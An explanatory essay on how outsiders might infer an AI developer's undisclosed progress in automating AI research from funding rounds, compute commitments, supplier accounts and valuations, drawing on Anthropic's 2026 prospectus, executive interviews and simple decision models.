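# Capital raises, chip orders and spending disclosures as signals of an AI developer's internal progress

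## What are the signals, and what would they be signals of?

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep much of their research private, but their finances are harder to hide. Training, testing and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which most developers rent from other companies and pay for with money from investors and customers. Funding rounds, contracts and company accounts therefore provide a partial public record of what a developer is buying and how much it expects to need. That record might show, before any product launch does, that a developer's research has sped up.

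The speed-up at issue is research automation, the use of AI to do AI research and engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It counts the use of AI for any part of the work as automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of AI agents that does everything. Anthropic has already reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An outsider would hope to detect far more automation than a developer has disclosed.

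Automating AI research could remain an ordinary productivity gain, or it could start a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further, with the stock of chips held fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates this loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. The two hardware loops would involve chip companies and building sites, where outsiders could see them, but the software loop could run inside one developer on machines it already has. This is why Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) warns that governance based on tracking hardware could quickly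 become outdated.

Outsiders want early notice because laws, safeguards and defences take a long time to prepare, and a fast feedback loop in AI research would leave little time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a possible case in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, and some observers regard AI research tools as no more remarkable than a better programming language.

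### One dollar, from investor to chip factory

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The asset's owner records this spending and then spreads the cost over the years of use. An ordinary expense, such as the cost of a service, instead counts against revenue in the period when the company uses the service. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in the future, which the buyer discloses before it spends the money.

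| Who pays whom | When they sign | When money, goods or services change hands |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays developer | The parties may announce a funding round | Developer records cash and new share capital, not revenue |
| Developer pays cloud company | Developer takes on a purchase commitment; cloud company adds the sum to its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it has not yet earned) | Developer records an expense; cloud company records revenue |
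| Cloud company pays chip designer | Cloud company takes on a purchase commitment | Cloud company records a capital expenditure; chip designer records revenue |
| Chip designer pays chip factory | Chip designer takes on a supply commitment | Chip designer records inventory, then a cost once it sells the chips; factory records revenue |

Anthropic is the best-documented case because in October 2026 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A developer can hold the money it raises for a while before spending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

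Money passes to the next company in the chain when Anthropic pays for compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company recorded $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense against $16.3 billion of revenue, or about 55 cents for each dollar of sales. Anthropic commits to paying much earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Cloud companies usually have to buy chips before they can deliver capacity, so companies later in the chain may spend first.

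Much of that spending goes to Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. About $60.1 billion of the data centre revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, broadly the biggest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia does not own the factories that make its chips. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so only about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue covered the cost of what it sold, and the chip factories shared that with memory makers and other suppliers. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is much more than one quarter's costs. The factories record capital expenditure when they buy new machines to fill the orders.

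Some suppliers also invest in the AI developers they sell to, so their investment may come back to them as revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its models, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's combined obligations to its customers and suppliers at $540 billion. An outsider who treats a funding round and a supply contract as separate pieces of evidence may therefore be counting one deal twice.

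### Why a developer's expansion appears in other companies' accounts

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and made about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments. Global Data Center Hub points out that the two larger figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the commitments. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's capital expenditure would have missed nearly all of its expansion.

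Renting suits a company that is growing faster than it could build. The landlord or cloud company puts up the money for the building, the power connection and the chips, and can borrow against the developer's promise to pay. Anthropic also gains time to choose its hardware. It described its strategy in the prospectus as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", accelerators being AI chips. (Google is the main exception among the leading developers. It builds its own data centres, so the compute for its AI research disappears into a much larger total for the whole group.)

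Outsiders sometimes learn about a developer from another company's filings. In May 2026 the rocket and AI company SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus became public five months later. Under the disclosed terms, either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which is a reason for caution about headline totals. Three months at the full rate comes to $3.75 billion, a small part of what three years would cost.

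A developer's payments are harder to track when they appear only within a supplier's total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through a journalist's reporting rather than a filing. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. In Microsoft's own results, that money was mixed with payments from many other customers.

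Anthropic's balance sheet will probably show more of its compute in future. The company has begun to lease chips directly and house them in dedicated data centres that partners run for it, and it expects this arrangement to supply a growing share of its compute. Such a lease generally goes onto the developer's balance sheet once it begins. By November 10, 2026, Anthropic's disclosed purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or under 8%, was due in the twelve months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

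### Five sources, none of which measures research

An outsider can look at five sources. Funding rounds show how much money a developer has raised and what investors think it is worth. Presentations, forecasts and other communications with investors show what the developer itself expects, though the public mostly sees them through leaks. Supply contracts with cloud and chip companies show how much compute a developer wants and for how long. Suppliers' financial results come out every quarter but combine many customers. The developer's own filings are the most detailed source, but a private company may publish none until it prepares to sell shares to the public.

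All of these signals concern money and compute in general. The capital share of research spending would be more directly relevant. This is the cost of compute for research divided by all research spending, including pay, and it should rise if AI is taking over work from human researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include it among their proposed metrics, but they want companies to track it and governments to collect it in confidence. They suggest that third parties using public sources could more feasibly start by estimating how developers divide their compute among uses and how many researchers they employ. Toner and colleagues also list the distribution of research spending as an indicator, but caution that evidence of how companies use AI internally tends to lag behind events.

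### How far a large order should move an outsider's opinion

Suppose a developer doubles its orders for compute. Whether this is evidence of research automation depends on how much more often developers double their orders when they are automating research than when they are not. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (chance of the observation if it is false)

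Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation leaves the odds unchanged, even if it involves billions of dollars.

Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a developer is automating its research far beyond what it has disclosed, and that its orders have a 60% chance of doubling if it is and a 40% chance if it is not. A doubling is then 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or 1:6, and the probability to only about 14%. In a group of 100 developers, ten would be doing this and six of them would double their orders, as would 36 of the other 90. Six of the 42 developers with doubled orders, or one in seven, would therefore be automating their research beyond what they have disclosed.

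These percentages are illustrative. If orders did not double, the probability would fall only from 10% to about 7%, so the absence of a doubling would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. To raise the outsider's probability from 10% to 50%, an observation would have to be nine times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise it to about 27%. But the signals here are often not independent. One purchase can appear as a commitment in the developer's filing, as contracted revenue at the cloud company and later as a sale at Nvidia, and it should count only once.

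The first percentage could be low. A developer that expects rapid progress may hold back from buying because a mistake could ruin it, and one whose software feedback loop has not yet run short of compute might not need to buy more. The second percentage could easily be high, because a developer with more customers needs more chips to serve them, whatever is happening in its research.

Customer demand is hard to rule out as the explanation for Anthropic's spending. Its revenue grew roughly two and a half times in a single quarter, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, and then rose another 45% to $16.8 billion in the third. Purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of the year, and leases not yet started grew more than sixfold. The faster growth of the commitments is only weak evidence of something beyond sales, because Anthropic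 arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, on terms of up to 20 years, and so has to buy for the customers it expects. The company itself wrote that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it had underestimated its needs in the past.

But the same prospectus gives the other hypothesis some support. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. Anthropic may well be buying for both purposes, and the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. The two explanations also overlap. If automated research produces better models, those models should sell better, and some of what looks like ordinary growth would be a result of the automation. An outsider who subtracted sales growth from the orders to isolate the research would therefore discard part of the signal.

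## How much of what a developer expects shows up in what it buys?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but he buys less compute than that forecast seems to call for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic had predicted such systems for late 2026 or early 2027, and Patel thought their work would be worth trillions of dollars. He reasoned that a company that believed this should want the biggest data centre it could get. Yet Amodei had recently been describing Anthropic's buying as more responsible than its competitors'.

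If Amodei's answer is right, a developer could be confident of a breakthrough and still order much as it would have without one.

### Ordering in 2026 for the revenue of 2027

Amodei forecasts the technology and the revenue separately. He gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three. He was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, saying it might take one or two years, or possibly five. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the drugs, and he pointed out that getting COVID vaccines to everyone took a year and a half.

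A developer has to commit to compute before it knows whether its expectations are right, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit early to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

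Amodei's example is harsh partly because the company in it spends as much on compute as it hopes to earn, which leaves no room for error. Later in the interview, he used a model in which each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute, and revenue of $800 billion would still cover that bill, though perhaps not staff costs as well. His other cases would still ruin the company. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

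Anthropic bought enough compute for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. It accepted some risk of turning customers away and some risk of paying for idle chips.

### Patel's objection

Patel doubted that slow sales should matter so much to the owner of a country of geniuses. If drug companies and banks did not want to hire the AI systems, the systems could start their own companies. They could also automate AI research, which requires no customers and would produce compounding gains.

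Amodei asked in reply whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. He thinks returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling adds about the same improvement. On that assumption, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion adds only as much as going from $3 billion to $10 billion, at a hundred times the cost. Patel answered that there would be plenty to gain if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but thought the buyer might go bankrupt before benefiting.

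This is probably his least secure reply. The logarithmic pattern comes from experience with training models, and it might not hold once models are doing the research. Automated researchers could make extra compute more valuable to a developer or, for a time, unnecessary.

Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was already spending the money. He estimated that it would build data centres drawing 10 to 15 gigawatts of power in 2026, with the figure roughly tripling each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. A gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so his 2029 figure implies annual spending of $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Patel had suggested that someone who believes in short timelines should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, which is more, but not vastly more. Amodei said that no one could supply that much starting in mid-2027.

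Patel pointed out that these figures were for the whole industry. His own guess for Anthropic was 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, or about $100 billion a year. Amodei said the numbers Patel was using were too small but would not give the real ones. The industry total and the supply shortage are little help to an outsider who wants to know what one developer expects. The shortage limits how much all companies can buy together, but each company can still compete for a larger share.

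Patel remarked that Amodei's position seemed compatible with that of someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this, and said it was hard for him to see how revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030. But Patel's remark identified a difficulty for outsiders. If a person who expects the money in three years and a person who expects it in ten would place similar orders today, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and an observer cannot infer from the orders which of them is in charge.

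### Compute first, customers second

Amodei also offered a toy model, with invented numbers, of what happens after a developer orders compute. The developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half to serve customers and half to train new models. The customer half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the developer makes a $50 billion profit if its forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the compute bill stays the same, but the split between customers and training changes. The middle row below is Amodei's case, and the other two apply his ratio of $3 of revenue per $1 of compute used to serve customers.

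| Demand | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than forecast | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| As forecast | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Stronger than forecast | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

A supplier's accounts would show the same $100 billion in all three cases, although the compute available for research varies from $30 billion to $70 billion. Research gets the most compute in the year when sales disappoint, so an outsider who learned that research had taken 70% of a developer's compute might mistake weak sales for a push towards research automation.

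Real developers have more control than the one in the toy model. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that the company sets a minimum amount of compute for model development and will not go below it, even if serving customers becomes harder (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026; transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). If the toy model's developer set a minimum of $40 billion, it could use only $60 billion of compute to serve customers, and when demand was strong it would turn away $30 billion of business.

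Anthropic also reserves compute for its own employees, whose use of its models speeds up the development of the next ones. Rao said in an interview that the company could earn billions of dollars by selling that capacity to customers instead. His remark is a rare public hint of how much Anthropic values AI help with its own work, which nobody could have worked out from the company's orders.

### When belief rises and orders do not

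Economists know the ordering decision as the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and brings in 3 if customers use it. Demand will be either low or high, and the developer is deciding whether to order the extra units that it would need only in the high case. Each extra unit gains 2 if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. With *p* as the probability of high demand, the order is worth making when

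*p* × 2 > (1 − *p*) × 1, which means *p* > 1/3.

A buyer with these costs should order for high demand even while thinking it unlikely. Now suppose that overbuying could bankrupt the company, and that the owners count the cost of each unneeded unit as 10 instead of 1. The condition becomes

*p* × 2 > (1 − *p*) × 10, which means *p* > 5/6.

The developer's confidence in high demand could rise from 10% to 80% and it would still not place the larger order.

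The next table adds a third possible level of demand to show how much an observer could miss. A cautious buyer and a bold one share a demand forecast. The cautious buyer orders up to the highest level that demand has at least a 5/6 chance of reaching, while the bold one requires only a 1/3 chance.

| | Chance of demand of 100 | Chance of 300 | Chance of 1,000 | Average forecast | Cautious buyer orders | Bold buyer orders |
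|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before good research news | 10% | 80% | 10% | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| After good research news | 10% | 30% | 60% | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The good news doubles the average forecast, and the bold buyer more than triples its order. The cautious buyer leaves its order unchanged because it buys for the level of demand it can count on, and the news has only made the best case more likely.

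Good research news might not move the forecast this far, because high revenue requires the technology to work and customers to adopt it in time. If a developer gives timely adoption a 50% chance, then even certainty about the technology leaves the chance of high revenue at 50%, well short of 5/6. A cautious developer's orders should therefore follow the revenue it can count on more closely than the capabilities it expects.

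The figure of 10 is arbitrary, and the example exaggerates how rigid orders would be. A developer can afford a few idle chips, and only a large excess would ruin it. Its orders would probably rise gradually as it grew more confident, until they reached the amount it could still pay for in a bad year. But that amount depends on its revenue, margins and cash, so the conclusion still holds.

Raising capital can also change what a developer orders, even if its beliefs stay the same. If new capital reduces the cost of overbuying from 10 to 4, the confidence threshold for placing the larger order falls from 5/6 to 2/3. A developer that was already 70% confident would then place the larger order. A developer's beliefs can also change without affecting its order, as long as its confidence stays on the same side of the threshold.

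An observer who knows how cautious a developer is can still learn something from its orders. If the cautious developer places the big order, it must think high demand is at least 83% likely. The same order from the bold developer implies only that it thinks high demand is at least 33% likely. Unchanged orders rule out very little in either case, particularly for the cautious developer.

### Anthropic plans for tenfold growth and gets more

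Anthropic's contracts give it good reason to fear overbuying. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts what the company must pay, much of it regardless of use, with what its customers have committed to pay it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized) were only about $10.8 billion. Few business customers had signed contracts that committed them to keep buying, though they may be less fickle than consumers, as Amodei had told Patel. Anthropic has since been offering discounts to those that accept multi-year minimums.

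Rao described the same dilemma as Amodei: "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." If Anthropic buys too little, he said, it cannot serve its customers or keep its models among the best. When a business grows exponentially, small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes, which Rao calls the "cone of uncertainty". His team looks at a range of scenarios one to two years ahead and works backwards to what it must order now. The team revises these scenarios constantly, because a quarterly forecast goes out of date too quickly.

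His account is a little bolder than the threshold example would suggest. Rao said Anthropic wants to be able to serve demand towards the top end of the range. It can afford to aim higher because it negotiates flexible contracts and can move almost any chip between customers and research. He also said that the company raises capital more because of the uncertainty than to cover losses. All of this makes overbuying less dangerous, which lowers the threshold. (Both executives had an interest in sounding disciplined, of course, since they were also addressing potential investors.)

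Even so, Anthropic bought too little compute. Amodei said at a company event in May 2026 that it had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth, "and yet we saw 80x" (CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*). He was annualizing one quarter's growth, so 80x means that revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the surge "too hard to handle" and blamed it for the company's difficulties with compute.

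Hardly any new compute arrived to meet the surge. Rao explained that Anthropic may have set the schedule for a quarter's deliveries twelve months earlier. The compute it received in early 2026 therefore reflected its expectations in early 2025, when its revenue was about a tenth as large.

Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, and that Amodei had signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute. Anthropic's orders then surged. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* says the company "scrambled" to sign cloud deals because demand for its coding and office products had surprised it. On this account, the surge was a response to sales that had already happened, so Anthropic's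 private expectations aren't needed to explain it.

Anthropic could also make up part of the shortage by paying more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of costlier short-term compute in a single quarter. The option to buy late gives a developer another reason to wait. Suppose that last-minute capacity in the earlier example costs 2 instead of 1. A developer that ordered too little then loses only 1 per unit, because it can still serve the customer at a smaller profit. The cautious buyer's threshold rises from 5/6 to 10/11 and the bold buyer's from 1/3 to 1/2, so orders would follow revenue even more closely.

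Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Steady tenfold growth from $10 billion would have produced about $68 billion by then, so the company was ahead of the path that Amodei had declined to buy for in full. Its commitments still look modest beside his forecasts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its October run-rate. Anthropic can sign more contracts before then, and presumably will if the revenue he forecasts materializes.

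### Developers that order ahead of their revenue

OpenAI has been the bolder buyer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that people should expect it "to take as much compute as we can" and to spend "ahead of progress", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble*. In late 2025 he called the company's plans "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing and that AI would be able to automate science (Fortune, 2025).

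Amodei estimates how much revenue will come and buys compute to serve it, while Altman, The Decoder reports, has said that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue". For a developer that thinks as Altman does, buying too little compute is a greater danger than buying too much. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI could stumble, but his example was that revenue might fall short if the company did not get enough compute.

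In early 2026 Anthropic reportedly intended to invest in at least ten gigawatts over several years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 in 2025 alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet", though they may have done the calculation and assumed a lower cost of failure. Two companies with identical forecasts could differ this much because one is more willing to take risks, so these figures don't show that OpenAI expected three times as much from AI as Anthropic did.

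The bold plans were also easy to revise. Futurism, citing CNBC, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, well under half of the $1.4 trillion it had talked of before. Futurism links the change to investors' unease about the cost of the AI build-out and to stronger competition. OpenAI could have cut its target for those reasons without lowering its expectations of the technology. By September 2026 the two companies' totals were much closer, at $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026).

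Lenders, like investors, influence how much a developer orders, because they finance many of the data centres that developers rent. They usually want a higher return when the tenant is a young company, since they have less evidence of how it would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have helped Anthropic overcome this by agreeing to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic or its data centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. Such a promise, or backstop, makes the debt cheaper, so a developer can expand further without becoming more optimistic. Broadcom and Google gain from each sale of the chips they make together, so they might offer the same support whether or not Anthropic's research was speeding up.

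## What do funding rounds and messages to investors reveal?

A developer whose sales don't yet cover its compute bill needs outside funding. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic raised money by selling shares, and Anthropic's partners also borrowed against its promise to pay rent. On March 31, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which is the value investors put on the whole company, including the cash they are adding. On May 28, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

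### What the totals contain

Both totals include money that was conditional or already promised. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), so these three companies account for about 90% of the round. But OpenAI will get $35 billion of Amazon's money only if it goes public or reaches a certain milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that big cloud companies had already promised. Excluding that $35 billion and $15 billion, OpenAI raised $87 billion and Anthropic $50 billion.

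OpenAI's ordinary cash needs account for nearly all of its $87 billion round. The company forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. An outsider who had seen that forecast would have learned little more from the size of the round.

The size of a round also depends on how much investors are willing to put in. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later settled for a target of up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The $11 billion figure is uncertain, because *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion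 Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) had relayed a higher one from CNBC in mid-November. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, so an outsider would have been wrong to take the smaller target as a sign of slower research.

The companies' stated plans for the money are even vaguer. OpenAI wrote that compute "advances research, improves products, expands access". Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), compute to meet demand, and products and partnerships. Neither company said how much it would spend on any of these, and almost any developer would describe its plans the same way.

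Anthropic did not mention research automation when it announced that it had raised $65 billion, although it had already handed much of its coding to AI. A week later, it reported in a blog post that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

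### How much of the price revenue explains

The valuation in a funding round could be more revealing than the amount raised, because investors can pay for progress that has not yet produced sales. A simple check is to divide each round's valuation by run-rate revenue and see whether the ratio rises from one round to the next.

Anthropic's February valuation below comes from Quartz (2026), and its February revenue comes from *Anthropic*, by the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026). OpenAI's 2024 valuation comes from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and its latest revenue comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

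| Company and date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | $4 billion | 39 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (public offering) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

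Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5 times and its revenue about 3.4 times. If investors had kept paying $27 for each dollar of revenue, the valuation would have reached nearly $1.3 trillion. Revenue growth more than explains the increase in valuation, as it does in every other interval in the table.

Investors may still have heard exciting news about research. They usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because it has less room to multiply in size, and that decline could mask a modest premium for good research news. Run-rate figures are also imprecise. Rolfes notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud resellers, including the resellers' share, while OpenAI's November figure is net.

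Rolfes also worked out what Anthropic would have to achieve to justify a valuation of $965 billion. For investors to earn 12% a year, the company must be worth about $1.5 trillion in 2030. That requires free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030, assuming it grows by 3% a year afterwards. At the margins Rolfes considers plausible, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue, or growth of 62% to 73% a year from a base of $50 billion. No software company has sustained that pace at this scale, but Anthropic had been growing much faster.

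But a valuation is an average over many possible futures. At the same margins, revenue of $1 trillion in 2030 would have made Anthropic worth two to three times its $965 billion valuation. An investor who gave that outcome a 35% to 45% chance, and expected to lose everything otherwise, would also have paid about $965 billion. We therefore can't tell from the price alone whether an investor was making this bet or confidently expected ordinary fast growth.

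Outsiders were not even forecasting Anthropic's sales well. In June Rolfes expected the company to make $35 billion to $44 billion in revenue in 2026. It recorded about $33 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at October's pace would bring the year's total to about $53 billion. Buyers who misjudged sales by this much probably did not have a precise view of the company's research.

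The check can't be used for a company with no revenue. Rolfes lists SSI, which has no sales, at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors can only be paying for future research, though much of the price may reflect the researchers' reputations.

### Why good news could delay a share sale

A developer with a breakthrough might avoid raising money, for a reason the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave in 1984. They considered managers who know more than investors do and act for the existing shareholders. If such managers have good private news, they know that investors are undervaluing the shares and that selling new ones would give part of the gain to the buyers.

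Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion and its owners know of a breakthrough that makes it worth $2 trillion. The developer wants to sell $100 billion of new shares to buy compute. The buyers get one eleventh of the company (100 ÷ 1,100). With the new cash, the company is really worth $2.1 trillion, so their stake is worth $191 billion and the owners have given away $91 billion. The buyers will also take an eleventh of whatever the compute earns. The sale therefore benefits the existing owners only if the compute produces a gain, beyond its own cost, greater than

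money raised × (true value ÷ investors' valuation − 1).

In this example, the threshold is $100 billion × (2 − 1), or $100 billion. Without hidden news, the two values are equal, so the threshold is zero and any profitable purchase justifies the sale.

A developer above the threshold sells shares anyway, while one below it can wait until the news is public, spend the cash it has, or borrow, since a lender receives a fixed repayment however valuable the company becomes. A pause in fundraising or a turn to debt could therefore fit a hidden breakthrough better than a record funding round would.

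The argument depends on investors not knowing the developer's internal results, but in a private round they may know them. A developer can show its results to a few large investors in confidence, and if they believe the results, they will pay a fair price. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings refer to a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI dated May 2023, nearly three years before Amazon's investment. However, the largest investors often back competitors too. Amazon owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company might hesitate to explain a secret research method to it, and some of the undervaluation would remain.

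A developer that would prefer to wait may also need the money now. In the example, a developer that would earn more than $100 billion from the extra compute should sell its shares now, even at a low price. OpenAI expected to burn $57 billion in 2027, so it could not go long without raising money. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, which gave it more freedom to wait.

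OpenAI's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to apply the theory. Altman said in September that the company would not go public that year because, with everything happening in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Under Myers and Majluf's theory, that decision might have suggested unannounced good news. But the New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, with SpaceX's choppy stock market debut a top consideration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later disclosed that the company had had a slowdown in the first half of the year. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reports that OpenAI was soon in early talks about selling shares privately, and it went ahead even after lowering its price. Owners who were sure the shares were worth far more would have had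 little reason to do that unless they needed the cash.

Anthropic's public offering is a slightly better test because the company was not short of money. In November it sold more than $100 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected. If its owners had privately thought the company was worth $3 trillion, the sale would have cost them roughly $100 billion. The sale is only weak evidence that they knew of no such breakthrough, because Anthropic also had some $900 billion of compute obligations to prepare for and a rival that wanted to list its own shares.

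A developer can avoid this problem by publishing its good news before it sells shares. Anthropic's blog post about AI-written code appeared days after the company had filed confidentially for its offering, and Nolan reports that some observers wondered whether it was meant to stir up excitement. The figures may be accurate, but an outsider should still expect a company about to sell shares to choose its most impressive ones.

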